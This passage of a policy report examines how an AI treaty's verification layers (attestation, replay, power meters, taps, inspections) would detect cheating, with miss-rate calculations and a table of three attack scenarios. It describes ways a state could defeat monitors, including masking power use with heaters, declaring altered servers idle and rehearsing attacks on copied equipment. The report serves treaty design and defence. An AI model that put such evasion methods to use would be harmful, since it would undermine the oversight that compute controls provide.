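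Other governments may not believe one state's accusation that another has violated the treaty. Roberts recounts that the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to convince many friendly governments, which came to doubt American evidence in general. Roberts adds that some governments find it easier to dispute evidence than to join in punishing a violator. Findings signed by engineers from both sides would give them less to dispute.

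Several treaties make the UN Security Council the last resort, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. It therefore matters whether a treaty lets inspections go ahead by default. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, an inspection needs 30 votes from a council of 51. Inspections would be much harder to stall under an AI treaty that copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule.

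The parties could also agree on penalties in advance. Daley proposes that they define what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) similarly proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. A limit on the suspect site's computing could take effect automatically after two weeks unless both sides agreed otherwise.

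It is unclear how much of this either government would accept. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a November paper by Chinese and Western researchers, proposes turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. That would help when a check fails, because the two sides can settle whether a record matches its hash more easily than whether a country has behaved responsibly. The paper discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It says they vary in maturity and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry.

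*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that the September summit between Trump and Xi produced a regular dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither side agreed to slow development, so there are not yet any limits to enforce when a check fails.

### When a new break makes every machine suspect

The six steps are designed for a single machine that has failed a check. If researchers publish an attack on a whole product line, reports from every machine of that type lose much of their value, even though no check has failed and the prover has done nothing suspicious. Isolating all of those machines could shut down a country's AI industry, so the parties need separate interim rules, which should take effect on the day the attack is published.

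How strict the rules must be depends on whether a state could finish a forbidden run before a repair arrives. The first three rows below use the times computer makers took to offer fixes for half of their products affected by serious flaws in Intel's older enclaves. The last row uses Petrie and Aarne's lowest estimate of how long new chips would take to displace old ones. In each row, the run reaches 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

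| Repair | Time | Accelerators needed to finish first | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware, HP | 25 days | 463 | 58 |
| Firmware, typical maker | 52 days | 223 | 28 |
| Firmware, Lenovo | 125 days | 93 | 12 |
| New chips | 3.7 years | 9 | 2 |

A threshold this low therefore rules out waiting for the repair. Even the fastest maker took long enough for the owner to finish a run on 58 servers, and a software attack could let the owner use all 1,250.

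More inspections help if the new attack is physical. Inspectors who open 50 servers a week would have about a 98 per cent chance of opening at least one of 13 altered servers within seven weeks. Against a software attack, the verifier should instead replay more of the recorded work and rely more on its own taps and power meters.

The verifier should also give attestation less weight. A valid report from an affected chip could still expose a careless cheat, but it should no longer be enough to clear a machine that other evidence casts doubt on. The verifier has to recheck older records too, because the prover may have known about the flaw before anyone published it. Cankaya suggests examining them with newer software, since a cheat would have had to predict what that software could detect.

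The limit on how much the machines may compute is the hardest rule to set. To keep the site below 10<sup>24</sup> operations for 52 days, the parties would have to run it at about 2 per cent of capacity. With a threshold of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, they would need no cap, because the site could not perform that many in 52 days even at full speed.

A less drastic option under the strict threshold is to split the site into groups of 64 accelerators connected only by slow, monitored links. Each group could still serve customers but would need about six months to reach the threshold alone. The links would have to be slower than ordinary internet connections, because otherwise the groups could train one model together.

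If the verifier has no taps or meters in place when the break appears, shutting down the affected machines may be the only safe interim rule. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that states signing a treaty to pause training today would probably have to do the same, switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed them to switch the machines back on.

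## How much assurance do the layers give together?

The parties can avoid a shutdown after another enclave is broken only if the remaining layers still catch cheating. Each layer will miss some violations, so negotiators need to know how often a violation would get past all of them.

### Three checks that each miss 30 per cent

Suppose a verifier uses attestation, replay and power readings to check a data centre, and each method misses 30 per cent of violations. If the methods fail independently, the second misses 30 per cent of what the first missed, leaving 9 per cent of all violations undetected. The third misses 30 per cent of those, leaving 2.7 per cent.

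Checks often fail for the same reason, however. Reliability engineers estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace to K. N. Fleming in 1975. The model assumes that a share of each component's failures, called β (beta), comes from a cause that disables all the components at once. The other failures are independent. If β is 20 per cent, the calculation has three steps:

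1. A fifth of each check's misses have a common cause. That is 6 per cent of all violations, and all three checks miss them together.
2. Each check also misses 24 per cent of violations independently. The chance that all three do so for the same violation is 0.24 × 0.24 × 0.24, or about 1.4 per cent.
3. Adding the two gives about 7.4 per cent, nearly three times the figure for independent checks.

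For n checks that each miss a share q of violations, the general formula is

share missed by all = βq + ((1 − β)q)<sup>n</sup>

These inputs are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the miss rates or β for AI verification.

| Number of checks | Missed by all if independent | Missed by all if β is 5% | Missed by all if β is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 9.6% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
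| 6 | 0.07% | 1.6% | 6.0% |

Adding checks does not reduce the common-cause part. Three checks with a β of 5 per cent miss less than six with a β of 20 per cent, so removing a shared weakness can help more than doubling the number of checks. Rausand and Lundteigen list shared design, software, maintenance staff and location among the things that make components fail together. Checks inside one prover's building share at least their location.

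For industrial sensors, a standard checklist gives a β between 1 and 10 per cent, and an older one goes up to 30 per cent. Those figures are for accidental failures, but a cheating state would look for a trick that defeats every check, so β could be much higher.

Layers can also strengthen each other, which the model leaves out. Baker and colleagues point out that a state needs people to find a chip's flaws or tamper with it, and any of them might talk. A whistleblower programme therefore makes the technical layers harder to defeat.

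The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) recommends the beta-factor model mainly where data are scarce or a simple method is enough. The commission's own models also allow for causes that disable only some of the components. A more serious problem for a treaty is that the beta-factor model was designed for identical components. After a software break, attestation might miss every violation while a power meter misses few, so examining each kind of break separately is better than using an average miss rate, which would be misleading.

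### Three breaks against the full design

The table shows how the layers would perform at the example site with 10,000 accelerators if the parties had installed all of them.

| Layer | Physical break of one machine | Software break of a whole generation | Stolen or misused certifying key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Fails for that machine | Fails for every machine of that generation | Fails for any chip the thief names |
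| Separate keys in each chip | Confine the break | Help little, as the same code works on every chip | Help little, as the thief can certify new keys |
| Seals and cameras | May reveal the break-in | Reveal nothing | Cameras may show chips leaving |
| Random inspections | Can find an added device | Find nothing | Can find that chips are missing |
| Network taps and replay | Can expose false records | Can expose false records | Can show less traffic than the reports imply |
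| Power measurements | Need a clamp on each supply cable | Building meter can reveal a large run | Can show that the site uses too little power |
| Staff and intelligence | Few people know | Few people know about the flaw, but more about a large run | May reveal the theft or a secret site |

In the first case, the state has to break 13 servers. The verifier receives normal reports from them, but each one leaves another device or repaired seal for inspectors to find. Three monthly inspections of 50 servers would miss all 13 about 20 per cent of the time, and 300 random replays would miss false records 5 per cent of the time. If the two checks are independent, both would miss the violation about 1 per cent of the time.

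If the state instead declares the 13 servers idle, replays cannot help, and the combined miss rate rises to 20 per cent again. A current clamp on each accelerator's supply cable would help, since an idle chip should draw little current.

After a software break, the verifier still receives normal reports from every server and finds the seals intact. If the state uses the whole site, the run takes only about 28 hours, so the building's electricity meter may be the best chance of catching it in time. The best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues simulated went undetected in 13 per cent of day-long observations, but the extra computing it requires would extend the run to between two and five days.

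Two days of readings would reduce the miss rate to 1.7 per cent if misses on the two days were independent. They probably aren't, because a disguise that works against the meter on Monday will probably work on Tuesday too. Repeated readings from one meter are therefore much weaker evidence than readings from two different kinds of equipment.

The verifier's task is harder if the state uses the software flaw on only 13 servers. Inspectors would find no added device, and the run would be too small to distinguish on the building's meter, so the verifier would have to rely mainly on replay and clamps on individual cables.

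With a certifying key, the state could send 1,000 of the 10,000 accelerators to a secret site and still produce reports that match a register of ID numbers. But the missing chips would no longer use power or produce heat at the declared site. If they were NVIDIA B200s, which use up to 1,200 watts each, they would account for up to 1.2 megawatts.

The state could run heaters to make up the difference in power use, which might hide the missing accelerators from the meters but not from an inspector. Inspectors who asked to see 29 accelerators at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one that was missing. Seals on the remaining servers would not help detect the missing accelerators.

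### What the design cannot see

Most of these layers work only at declared sites. If they miss 7.4 per cent of violations there, but the verifier misses half of all secret sites, a rational cheater will build a secret site. The scheme's overall miss rate is then about 50 per cent, and better checks at declared sites would not lower it.

Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Inspectors could also check new data centres for hidden rooms, and suppliers of other specialised equipment could report their sales. Chips sold before the treaty would be harder to trace. A country could combine small violations at declared and secret sites, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking in each place for violations half as large as the treaty limit.

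According to Cankaya, the hardest violation to detect is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. The declaration would be accurate, so the hashes would match, the replay would give the same answers and the power readings would look normal. The verifier would need software in the isolated room to read the requests and answers and classify their purpose, which is much harder to define than whether two hashes match.

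Small changes to an approved model are another problem. According to Ansari, further training of a finished model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used to create it. For a model created with 10<sup>24</sup> operations, 1 per cent would take 100 accelerators about 28 hours at full speed. A treaty that limits only large training runs might not prohibit such further training, and a treaty that does prohibit it would need checks precise enough to detect it.

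A state can also rehearse an attack on copies of the monitoring equipment and use it only once it works reliably. Cankaya argues that the attack must still defeat every layer each time, and that the monitor must keep producing plausible results, because the verifier would notice missing data if it were disabled.

How much protection repeated checks give depends on how reliable the attack is. An attack that escapes each check 99 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of escaping 100 independent checks, but at 99.9 per cent that chance rises to 90 per cent. Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts, so a verifier cannot assume that repeated use will expose an attack. Using equipment that the state has never been able to copy or study would make an attack harder to rehearse, but the state will want to examine anything installed in its buildings.

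### What more layers cost

Harack and colleagues ask how much money, security and computing speed states would give up, and how much delay they would accept, for a little more certainty. Cankaya expects states to accept monitoring equipment only if it costs less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For accelerators that cost $25,000 each, 1 per cent is $250, which would have to cover every tap, sensor and replay computer.

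Baker and colleagues say that precise measurements might require a sensor or tap for every AI chip. NVIDIA alone was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so a treaty could require millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but would leave more room for hidden work.

Each added device could contain a back door for spying or sabotage, and the layers can interfere with each other. For example, taps between AI chips can check the traffic only if it is unencrypted or the host shares the key. Encrypting those links protects the host's model, so the host may have to weaken that protection for the taps to work.

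More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of three checks raises 88 a year, the site will have 264 a year. Power clamps could raise far more. Kimpson's single false alarm in 8.8 hours is too little data to establish a rate, but if every clamp raised false alarms that often, 10,000 clamps would raise about 27,000 a day.

The verifier could choose to act only when at least two of the three checks raise an alarm. But if each check independently misses 30 per cent of violations, the verifier would then miss 21.6 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent if it acted on any single alarm. The benefit of adding layers therefore depends on having enough staff and equipment to investigate alarms from a single layer.

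The host also exposes more of its secrets as layers are added. A power reading reveals much less than a copy of the network traffic, and interviews with staff could reveal things that no instrument records. Harack and colleagues suggest that a host might accept checks more readily if they took place some time after the work, when the information was less sensitive. Delayed checks would suit a treaty that needs only proof of past compliance, but they would not stop a training run that takes 28 hours.

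### How much weight should enclaves bear?

Gloria Z would build on commercial enclaves and strengthen them. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already design AI services around enclaves so that customers can check the company cannot read their data. A treaty could add its own rules to software that companies already have a reason to make secure. Gloria Z thinks the security flaws are numerous but fixable, and that the biggest problem is the lack of open, inspectable hardware.

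Both Harack et al. and Baker et al. would use enclaves alongside other evidence. Baker et al. think chip security could eventually give the most precise evidence, because verifiers using the other layers have to infer a chip's work from outside.

Cankaya would avoid relying on any chip that both states must trust, and would have each state check the results with its own processors.

The three positions are closer than they first appear. Gloria Z also wants power and network measurements, memory challenges and replay, and regards the completeness of declarations as an unsolved problem. Gloria Z describes one technique that replays declared work inside enclaves. If those enclaves had the same design as the ones under suspicion, a single software break could defeat both the original report and the check on it. Cankaya's separate processors would avoid that particular common cause of failure.

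Part of the disagreement is about whether engineers can fix enclaves faster than attackers find new flaws. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD enclaves and roots of trust. But they note that phone security has improved. Publicly known methods of bypassing an iPhone's secure boot now work only on phones that haven't been updated in years. This is encouraging for cloud customers, though a state could have unpublished methods.

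Separate security hardware can also be broken. One expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had got hold of. This is a problem for Cankaya's taps and replay computers too, although the parties could replace those without replacing the AI chips.

They also disagree about whether rival states could ever trust the same advanced chip. Gloria Z thinks open designs could make the important parts inspectable and expects demand to make manufacturing more open. Cankaya points to the nuclear prototypes and doubts that inspectors could rule out a hidden change.

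Commercial demand may not produce the security a treaty needs. Gloria Z concedes that companies gain little from protecting their products against the most capable states. Baker and colleagues found that chipmakers rarely hire leading outside laboratories to attack their hardware. Even companies that pay for reports of flaws seldom offer more than $100,000, which is small compared with what a state might gain from keeping a flaw secret. Governments could pay for better testing, but then they would be funding a treaty product rather than relying on the market.

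The case against relying on enclaves also depends on an alternative being ready. Harack and colleagues think the parties might be able to design and install separate verification hardware in as little as several months of focused work. Cankaya wants a system that the parties could build from existing parts and deploy in weeks or months. Baker and colleagues are less optimistic about the strongest network taps, which would require changes to the hardware that connects AI chips. If those taps took years, the parties might have to use commercial enclaves in the meantime, despite their flaws.

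The best choice may therefore change over time. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with methods that are easier to deploy and adding stronger chip security later. A treaty that had to begin within a year would have to use today's enclaves, whose weaknesses are well documented. If the parties had several years to prepare, they could require better chips, but they would still need a way to check that the factory had built them as agreed.
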